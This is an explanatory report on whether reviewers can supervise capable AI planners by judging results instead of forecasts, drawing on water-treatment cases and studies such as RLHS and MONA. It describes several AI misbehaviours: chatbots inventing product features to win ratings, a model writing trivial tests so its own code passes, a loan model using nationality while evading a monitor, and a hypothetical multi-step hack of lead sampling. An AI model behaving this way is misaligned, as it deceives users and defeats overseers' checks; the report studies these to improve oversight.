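# Judging AI plans by observed outcomes instead of predicted consequences

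## The idea of judging a plan by its results

AI systems will sometimes propose plans whose consequences no one involved can work out. One response is to judge such a plan by its results, which means running all or part of it, observing what happens, and then deciding whether it was good. People often do this outside AI. A patient stays on a drug that helps her without knowing why it helps, and an investor keeps a fund manager whose picks he could never have made himself. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sound way to supervise AI systems that plan better than their supervisors do.

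In this report, the *planner* is the AI system that proposes the plan, and it may also carry the plan out. The *reviewer* is the person, committee or software tool that decides whether the plan is good, or whether it may start or continue. In *foresight evaluation*, the reviewer judges a plan before it runs, based on the consequences the reviewer predicts. In *hindsight evaluation*, the reviewer judges it after some or all of it has run, based on whatever results reach the reviewer. An *outcome* is what the plan brought about, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *measurement* is the reading, report or rating through which the reviewer learns of an outcome, and it can differ from the outcome itself.

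### Why foresight can fail

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers, and they could not tell which move it would choose next. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that this is because anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted move.

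A reviewer who is given a plan only has to work out what will follow from it, but even this can be beyond people. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its thirty-seventh move in the second game looked like a blunder. The move baffled top players even though they could see it on the board, and they recognized it as brilliant only after the game had ended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA*, a paper on training methods, that no human overseer could have predicted how much advantage the move would bring.

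Unlike moves in Go, which follow a few fixed rules, plans for the real world act through physics, bodies, markets and institutions that people understand only in part. *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses this point. Yudkowsky writes that a thirteenth-century engineer shown the correct design of an air conditioner still would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of nature that nobody then knew. He also claims that if people can work out all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This is too strong as a general rule, since a reader can sometimes check a mathematical proof that they could never have found. The claim is more plausible for plans whose effects reach people through a messy environment.

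A reviewer can fail to foresee a plan's results even when the planner is no cleverer than the reviewer. Arbital's entry allows for a system that is less competent than people overall but searches a part of the options that people handle badly. A planner can also be wrong about its own plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. If a reviewer had asked that agent about the consequences, its answer would have been honest but wrong. Capability still matters most in the paper's account, which takes as a working assumption that supervision gets harder as the capability gap between the system and its overseer widens, especially at machine scale and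 speed.

In some kinds of forecasting, language models already outperform people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared the two at judging business ventures whose results nobody could yet know, and the models did better. The paper warns of an "augmentation trap", in which human oversight makes decisions worse because the model was already the better forecaster. It limits the finding to cases where everyone evaluates the same standardised information, and it leaves open whether people are still better at devising strategies. But a reviewer in foresight evaluation does something similar when judging a proposal from a written description.

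### What waiting appears to offer

Judging a plan by its results seems to avoid the difficulty of predicting its consequences. The thirteenth-century engineer can feel that the air from a running air conditioner is cold without knowing any thermodynamics. A weak Go player who could not have said whether AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was good can count the score at the end of the game.

Results are, in one sense, the more natural thing to look at when the planner is very capable. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how people dealing with such a program become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to win at chess. A reviewer who is unsure of a planner's aims has no such basis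 for confidence, so watching what happens is one of the few sources of evidence left.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, compares the two kinds of evaluation using the example of an AI adviser to a business. Developers could train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns to recommend trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine each option thoroughly. Ought prefers the second approach and notes that foresight can be reliable. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before seeing it work, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Hindsight evaluation is appealing where nobody has that kind of understanding.

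Much of AI training already judges actions by their results. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Training usually aims to maximize a sum over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest reward depends only on the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. Such rewards are easy to compute wherever an automatic checker exists, as in mathematics and coding, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. For advice, conversation and most other work, no such checker exists, so developers ask people. In *reinforcement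 learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare or rate the system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

Human feedback usually relies on foresight, even though the rater sees a finished answer. The answer is the planner's output, while "outcome" here means what happens later, when somebody acts on it. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat, for example, has not yet bought anything and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the consequences, real or simulated, before they give a rating, and describes this as "relieving them of the burden of foresight".

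### A city's drinking water

Suppose a city asks an AI system to cut the cost of its drinking water. The system proposes a cheaper chemical for clearing mud out of river water at the treatment plant. A panel of the utility's engineers reviews the plan and finds no mistake in it. But the engineers cannot predict what the altered water will do inside thousands of old pipes, joints and taps, some of which contain lead, so they consider trying the plan to find out.

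Different results would then reach the panel at very different speeds. The savings show up on invoices within weeks. If the new water corrodes the pipes, it does so over months or years, and lead gets into the water after it leaves the plant. If children drink that water, the harm to their development is permanent. What the panel knows about the lead depends on how somebody fills the sample bottles.

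The city is invented, but similar problems have occurred in real cities. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) reports that utilities in Greenville and Durham, North Carolina, switched from alum to ferric chloride to clear their water, and the new chemistry corroded lead solder in household plumbing. Greenville had no lead pipes, according to its plants manager. Health officials in Durham traced one child's lead poisoning to a tap whose water had more than 800 parts per billion of lead, when the federal action level was 15.

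Officials in Flint, Michigan, moved the city to river water in April 2014 to save money. Residents complained about the colour, taste and smell almost at once, but officials insisted that the water was safe. The city went back to its old supply in October 2015. Trejo, Yeomans-Maldonado and Jacob (2024) note in *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* that the tap water was still unsafe then, because a protective mineral film had to form again inside the pipes.

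Durham's utility and its health officials sampled the same child's tap by different methods. Before filling its bottle, the utility removed the aerator, the small screen at the mouth of the tap, along with the particles of lead solder it had caught. The health officials left the screen on, as a family filling a pot would. Renner thinks this difference may partly explain how the city passed its official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in a memo that running the tap before the test can also lower the reading (EPA 2016). According to a fact sheet (EPA 2024), the agency's latest lead rule requires that the water stand in the plumbing for at least six hours, and forbids instructions to flush the tap before that or to remove the aerator. In homes with a lead service line, the pipe from the water main to the house, the sampler must keep the fifth litre as well as the first,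 because the fifth is more likely to have been sitting in the lead pipe.

### Three uses of outcomes

"Judging by results" covers three different decisions.

One use of judging plans by their results is to train a planner. The reviewer's verdict becomes an *outcome-based reward*, a training signal computed from the results of the system's actions. The city might run thousands of proposed treatments on a test rig or in a simulation, score each by its cost and the lead it releases, and train the planner to produce high-scoring proposals more often. No single plan matters much, because the scores are used to change the planner and so affect every plan it makes afterwards.

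Results can also help decide whether a plan that is already running should continue. The engineers might try the new chemical in one district and set a *checkpoint*, where execution halts until somebody has reviewed the results so far. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why this use is hard to avoid with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, and testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single answers. Some of the assessment therefore has to happen while the agent is working. Shah and colleagues likewise count deployment in stages among the main protections against an AI system's honest mistakes.

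The panel still has to decide how far to trust the planner next time. If the first treatment saved money and the lead readings stayed low, the panel may read the planner's next proposal less closely. People do seem to work this way. According to *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a central theme of research on automation is that users revise their trust based on the behaviour and outcomes they observe. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study by the AI company Anthropic in which new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Growing trust is only part of the explanation, since the tasks also became more ambitious and the product improved over the same period.

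AI systems that work in teams show a similar pattern. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a teammate with a reliable record roughly 60 to 85 percent less than versions of the same models that had no memory of the record. Smaller models hardly changed how much they checked.

A result can be useful for one of these decisions and useless for another. If the city discovers a rise in lead after three years, it is too late to stop the plan before it does harm. The result could still be used to train the next planner, and it should certainly affect how much the panel trusts this one.

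### The argument in five premises

The case for letting results stand in for prediction has five premises:

1. Results are easier to judge than forecasts.
2. Results reveal enough about whether the plan was a good one.
3. Results arrive in time for the decision that depends on them.
4. Any harm along the way is small, or somebody can undo it.
5. What the reviewer sees is what happened.

From these it follows that the reviewer need not predict as well as the planner does.

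The first premise is that a reviewer can judge a plan's results more easily than forecast them, even if judging them is still hard. For example, engineers who could never model the chemistry of every pipe in the city can still compare a lead reading with a legal limit.

A low reading does not settle whether the plan was good, which is the question the second premise addresses. Results also depend on luck and on events such as droughts, so a bad plan can turn out well or a good one badly. Ideally, the panel would compare the reading with the *counterfactual*, the lead level the city would have had if it had kept the old chemical. The results also have to cover the effects that matter. A panel that looked only at the invoices would have a clear and correct result that was nearly useless for judging the plan.

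Under the third premise, how soon results must arrive depends on the decision they inform. News of corrosion has to come before many people have drunk the water if it is used to decide whether to stop the plan, but it can come much later if it is used to train the next planner.

The fourth premise concerns the harm done in getting the evidence, whereas the earlier ones concern its quality. Even a prompt and perfectly informative result requires running the plan, and if the plan was bad, the people who drank the water have already been harmed. Keeping the harm small and keeping it reversible are separate protections. The engineers could try the chemical on one street, which limits how many people it can hurt, or they could rely on switching back, which helps only with damage that switching back repairs.

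The fifth premise is that the measurement reflects the actual outcome. It fails if the sampler unscrews the aerator, whether from habit or to pass the test. The failure would be worse if the planner itself could influence the readings.

The argument needs all five premises at once, and they can hold for one plan and fail for the next. If one fails, foresight evaluation does not become reliable, because the reviewer may be a poor judge both before and after the plan is carried out. Even when all five hold, the reviewer must still do some predicting, though not as well as the planner. To rely on the third and fourth premises for a particular plan, the reviewer needs some idea of how slowly its worst effects could appear and how bad they could be. The engineers must have thought of lead, or nobody will sample for it, but they don't need to forecast how much of it the new water will dissolve.

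## What a reviewer gains by seeing the result

GoEx, a system for running actions that language models propose, is built on the assumption that people can check an action more easily after it has run than before. This is the first premise of the case for judging by results. How far it holds depends on what causes a reviewer's mistakes.

A reviewer who judges a plan by its predicted consequences can predict the wrong outcome, and can also misjudge how good the predicted outcome would be. A reviewer who waits for the result doesn't have to predict it. They still have to judge how good it is, though, and they rely on a measurement of the result that may be wrong.

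Let s be what the plan really brings about, ŝ what the reviewer predicts, and m what the measurement shows. V gives the true worth of a state, and U gives the worth that the reviewer assigns to it. The reviewer's errors are then:

- Foresight: U(ŝ) − V(s) = [U(ŝ) − U(s)] + [U(s) − V(s)]
- Hindsight: U(m) − V(s) = [U(m) − U(s)] + [U(s) − V(s)]

The last bracket is the same in both lines. It is the mistake the reviewer would make about the outcome even with perfect knowledge of it, and waiting does nothing to it. Waiting replaces the forecasting error in the first bracket with a measurement error, so it usually helps if the measurement is closer to the truth than the forecast was. (The two brackets can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, in which case better information makes the verdict worse, but no reviewer can plan on that.)

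Suppose the engineers on the city's water panel predict that the cheaper chemical will leave 3 parts per billion of lead at the tap. The true level turns out to be 12, and tests of sample bottles give 9. Seeing the test result reduces the panel's error from 9 parts per billion to 3. But if the panel also treats any level under 15 as harmless, when 12 in fact harms some of the children who drink the water, it will approve the plan whether it relies on the forecast or the test result.

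If the true figure is 30 and the samples test at 22, seeing the result leads the panel to correctly reject a plan it would have approved on its forecast. If the true figure is 12 but the sampler runs the tap first and unscrews the aerator, the samples might test at 2. That result is further from the truth than the panel's own guess, but the panel will probably trust it more because it came from a laboratory.

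### How badly experts forecast

The forecasting error is convenient to measure in AI research, because experts can predict whether an idea will work and researchers can then test it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave panels of five specialists descriptions of competing methods from published papers, without the results, and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. The panels' majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. When the team counted only the best performer on each topic, whom they chose after seeing the answers, accuracy rose only to 60 percent.

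Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs. It reached 64.4 percent accuracy on the same 45 pairs and 77 percent on the full test set of 1,585, while models without that training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same task with much smaller models. Training can therefore reduce the forecasting error without waiting for results, but Wen and colleagues concede that their system is a black box, so a reviewer gets a prediction with no reasons to examine.

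Their answer key also shows how people and programs can misread a result that is already known. Language models had extracted the winners from the tables in the papers, and student checkers found 11 percent of the labels wrong in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5 percent in the last. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower number wins. For example, a high attack success rate is good if the paper proposes an attack, but bad if it proposes a defence. Someone who gets this backwards picks the wrong winner despite reading the number correctly, which is an error in the last bracket.

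### The same ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how experts' opinion of an idea changes after someone carries it out. They began with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, taken from an earlier study in which reviewers had scored them as written proposals. Researchers had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest.

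The team recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics they preferred. Twenty-four received an AI idea and 19 a human one, and nobody told them which. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the finished projects.

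Average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, moved as follows:

| | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The human ideas' overall score may have fallen because reviewers are harsher on papers than on proposals. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures, which harshness alone cannot explain. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, though with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. Proposals' scores mostly correlated only weakly with the scores of the finished projects.

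Reviewers overrated the AI's proposals by a point or two and got the human ones about right, so a reviewer choosing between them from the proposals alone would have leaned towards the AI's for no good reason. This is worrying for anyone who has to approve AI-written plans, because a consistent bias doesn't average out over many ideas as random mistakes would.

The written reviews help explain this. Reviewers who read proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper that would result. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Almost all reviewers who saw the experiments considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. A careful reader could probably have spotted some of these problems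 in the proposals. Seeing a result therefore helps partly by directing the reviewer's attention, and a good checklist for proposals might provide some of that benefit without any experiments.

Reviewers also gave some proposals credit for work that nobody ended up doing. One AI idea included a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs, and a reviewer specifically praised this. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened to six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, but the results held when the team left those six out.

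The two sets of scores are opinions from different people, so the study shows how much the scores differed but only suggests that the later ones were more accurate. The main reason to think they were is that the later reviewers could look at test results and code. The ideas were also small in scope, and the AI that wrote them is now well behind the best models, so the size of the gap between the scores may have changed.

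Seeing these results took about 4,400 hours of skilled work, whereas an expert needed less than an hour to review a finished project. Far less labour is needed where software can both run an idea and score it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for two problems in training language models. A model proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, the software ran them, and the model received the scores before proposing the next batch. Within ten rounds, this raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other problem, it cut a training run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human experts had got it down to 2.1. On that second problem, a model given earlier scores also found better ideas than one that produced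 the same number without feedback. The scoring needed safeguards, because during development some ideas did well only by leaking to the network the text it was supposed to predict.

### Move 37

The best-known case of experts misjudging a good decision is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five games to nil, as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move helped win the game and overturned centuries of received wisdom.

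When Lee resigned after 211 moves, everyone knew that AlphaGo had won, but they did not yet know that move 37 was good, because a strong player can make a bad move and still win. The win gave experts a reason to go back to the position and work out what the move had done. A beginner who saw the same result could have concluded only that AlphaGo was the stronger player that day.

Not every expert had to wait for the result. Fan Hui was puzzled at first, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected with the 18 AlphaGo had already placed. He had spent months advising the team that built the program, so he knew its style better than the commentators did. His experience suggests that familiarity with a planner can partly substitute for seeing the result.

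Late in the same game, commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a plain blunder because it seemed to give Lee a chance. AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it chooses a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty points. A reviewer who judges play by the margin would mark such moves down in advance and again after a narrow win, because the reviewer's standard is wrong and seeing the result can't correct it.

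### Results that take an expert to judge

Many plans, such as those for research projects, end in a result that only an expert can evaluate, whereas a game of Go has an agreed winner.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and delivered complete papers, which would have looked like success to someone outside the field.

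One member of each original research team then graded the agent's paper on a scale of 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen gave one paper a 1, objecting that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa gave the other a 2 and called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both scores were clear rejections. The graders had each worked on the same question for months, so they could tell whether the experiments were useful and not just thorough.

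The AI reviewers were less reliable than the experts. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject", while the experts' verdict was far harsher. It mentioned many of the flaws that the experts found decisive but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents added caveats in response. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

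*How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* compares that tool with human reviewers on papers that conferences had accepted or rejected. On average, the humans scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. The comparison favors the humans because conferences base their decisions largely on human scores.

Human experts also disagree when they judge finished work and don't have to forecast anything. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same set of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

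The study by Kirgis and colleagues has weaknesses as evidence about reviewing. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both papers were poor, so the study also can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. For the first premise, though, it is enough that judging a finished result may still take most of the expertise needed to produce it.

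### Failures that raise no error

Programming agents often leave a reviewer almost nothing to look at, because the only sign of success is that no error message appeared. An agent might replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, see no error, and move on. If the file had shifted by one line since the agent last read it, the edit will have overwritten the wrong lines.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often such silent failures occur. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 real Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, and expressed each edit in several formats. Althoubi then slightly disturbed the files or the edits, as can happen after an agent reads a file but before its edit arrives. After a one-line shift, edits that relied on line numbers silently corrupted 99.1 percent of files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time even in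 undisturbed files, because two functions can share a name. Edits that quoted the existing code and required an exact match never failed silently. If the quoted code had changed, the edit failed with an error that the agent could act on.

Althoubi concludes that a lightweight check should come before the action. Later checks can miss a silent failure. A test passes if it doesn't touch the damaged part of the file, a second AI model may overlook a subtle error, and a person can't inspect every action of a fast agent. Automatic undo doesn't help either if it starts only when someone notices an error. The study's own safeguard looks for the quoted code in the file and rejects the edit unless it finds one clear match. It let through one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it also rejected many edits that would have been fine. On disturbed files, it completed 51 percent of single edits, compared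 with 98 percent for a looser matching method that silently misplaced 2.3 percent.

A similar checker for typed commands tests whether the program exists, the command is well formed and its options are real. It caught 95.8 percent of 7,944 invalid commands, typically in under 3 milliseconds. It also wrongly flagged between 7 and 10 percent of valid commands, depending on how cautiously Althoubi set it.

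Althoubi constructed these errors deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents make them. In a small trial with a Claude model, all 42 commands and 9 edits were valid. The checks also don't test meaning, so they pass a well-formed command that deletes the wrong database or a correctly placed edit that contains faulty logic.

Checks like these are a form of foresight evaluation, but they require so little prediction that the reviewer's forecasting skill hardly matters. The water panel could also confirm, before anyone opens a valve, that the delivery contains the right chemical and that the pump is set to the right dose. Neither check requires knowing how old pipes will react, and each prevents a mistake that might take months to appear in a lead reading.

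### Effects that nobody looked for

A measurement covers only what somebody chose to measure. In one run studied by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents saved an access token, a kind of password, in the project's code repository. The graders were assessing a research paper, which would not have revealed this. The researchers found the token because they also read the logs of the agents' actions.

The more open-ended a plan is, the more unexpected effects it can have. The city's panel may sample kitchen taps for lead without checking what the new water does in a dialysis clinic, or what the treatment plant now releases into the river. Forecasts have the same gap, since people don't predict effects they haven't thought of. Running the plan at least gives someone a chance to notice them. Whether a reviewer does depends partly on what they receive. The experts who reviewed the executed research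 ideas had a paper and all the code, and they raised problems that no one had asked them to look for. A reviewer who receives only a single score can't do that.

Sometimes the people affected supply the missing evidence themselves, as Flint's residents did with their early complaints about the water.

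## Hindsight or foresight feedback in training AI systems

Experts misjudged research proposals and Go moves even though nobody was trying to mislead them, but training an AI system on people's forecasts can reward the system for misleading people. If the system earns reward whenever a person expects good results from its output, it can earn more either by improving the results or by raising the person's expectations, and raising expectations is often easier.

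Two training methods from early 2025 reflect opposing views on whether evaluators should see the results of an AI system's actions. Liang and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows raters the consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be without considering what actually happened.

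### Ratings that reward false hopes

A person who rates advice at the end of a chat often has little evidence about its consequences except the chat itself. Liang and colleagues describe the problem by averaging one quantity, G(s, z), in two ways. G(s, z) is the benefit a user can expect after a chat if the world is in state s and the user leaves in state of mind z. It is the sum of the rewards from the steps that follow, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. The state of mind matters because it determines what the user does next, such as which television to buy.

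- Foresight value: F = E[G(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z), the user's beliefs about the world after the chat
- Hindsight value: H = E[G(s, z)], with s drawn from w(s), the predictions of a world model that has not read the chat

E is the average over possible states. A world model is a program that simulates outcomes. The chat can change H only by changing what the user does, but it can change F by changing either what the user does or what the user believes. An assistant trained on F can therefore earn reward by making the world seem better than it is.

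Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale has that resolution. Liang and colleagues score the outcome as 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. If an honest chatbot says that none of the sets will do, the shopper leaves, and the foresight score F and hindsight score H are both 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K, F rises to 1 because the shopper expects a perfect purchase, but H falls to −1 because the television they buy isn't 8K.

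How far ahead raters need to see depends on how much the distant future matters, which is set by the discount factor γ. If they see N further steps, their comparison of two assistants is off by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward possible in a single step. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the error is at most about 0.05 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it could be as much as 60 out of 100. Harm from lead can last for decades, so the city's water panel would need a γ close to 1 and would have to see very far ahead.

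### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested their method on shopping chatbots built from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. In each scenario, a store offered three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher, which differed in price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of the purchase and judged which of two stores had given better service. Some chatbots learned from judgments made right after the chat, and others from judgments made once the customer knew whether the purchase met the stated requirement.

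With on-the-spot judgments, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One Llama-2 chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. With hindsight judgments, the same model had a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. The chatbots that learned from on-the-spot judgments often invented or exaggerated good features and left out bad ones. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

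The team then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario and a chatbot. Participants asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy an item, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

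| | Ordinary feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought, so a developer who had only the first row would have seen no reason to change the training method.

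On-the-spot ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot, but not significantly for the ordinary one. People could apparently judge advice fairly well from the chat when training had not taught the chatbot to mislead them.

The participants did not spend their own money and took about five minutes each, so their regret was milder than a real buyer's. The training used only simulated customers. To check their realism, the team showed ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each, and the simulated judge preferred the same store as the human majority every time. Ten scenarios are few, but people and language models have little to disagree about when shopping for a listed feature.

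The training used only shopping scenarios, but it also affected behaviour outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up claims, the original Llama-3 model averaged 0.44, the version trained with ordinary feedback 0.43 and the RLHS version 0.50.

### The prediction moves to a world model

In RLHS, a world model predicts outcomes so that raters don't have to. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the world model is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. They tested this by simulating outcomes with the small chatbot's own model. The simulations were less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for on-the-spot ratings.

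The argument covers what an assistant says about the options, but an assistant also influences which option people choose. Suppose a world model's predictions about one water treatment chemical are too optimistic. A planner trained on its simulations will learn to recommend that chemical, and can do so without deceiving anyone. The shopping experiments hardly tested this problem, because the world model only had to determine whether a product had a feature. For the city's pipes, it would have to predict corrosion that even the engineers cannot predict.

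Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The RLHS chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, so the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of "partial hindsight", in which the rater learns only about the chosen item. They also trained chatbots with full information about every option, which aligned ratings with true utility. That is possible in a simulated store, but outside a simulation nobody can observe how the rejected options would have turned out.

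### Approval in place of results

Farquhar and colleagues are more worried about cheating that takes several steps. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in one step by flattering its user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the high score only in combination. The city's planner might recommend moving the lead sampling to newer buildings, then months later recommend the cheaper chemical. Moving the samples looks harmless and earns nothing on its own. Together, the recommendations produce savings and low lead readings, regardless of how much lead is in the tap water of older houses.

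Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans even if no one involved thinks of them, because it gives an early action credit for the reward that later actions bring. MONA removes that credit and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA chooses the action that maximizes rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i, and Aᵢ is an *approval reward*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The sum leaves out later rewards, which makes the training "myopic", but the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead.

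A planner that trains this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful. It gains nothing from moving the lead samples unless the panel thinks moving them is a good idea, even if the panel would never have discovered the trick. This is the method's main advantage, because most other remedies require somebody to notice the bad behaviour first.

MONA can also produce a planner that outperforms its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward equals the value an expert could expect to achieve from the resulting position, the trained planner will do at least as well as the expert. The expert only has to evaluate positions, while the planner searches all the available actions for the one that leads to the best position. If approval were based on the best possible play, MONA would find the best possible plan, but an overseer who could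 give such approval would have little need for the planner.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments where a model can earn more reward by cheating over several steps. In one of them, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for each problem and earned reward if they were valid and correct, even if they covered only a trivial part of the problem. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests.

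After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version called the standard sorting function. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of good tests not used in training.

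Both versions received the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the choice of tests. The team had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways. The experiment shows that cutting the link between steps can prevent such a hack, but it doesn't measure how often the hack would arise in normal use.

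In another environment, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its summary alone. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality without alerting the monitor. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

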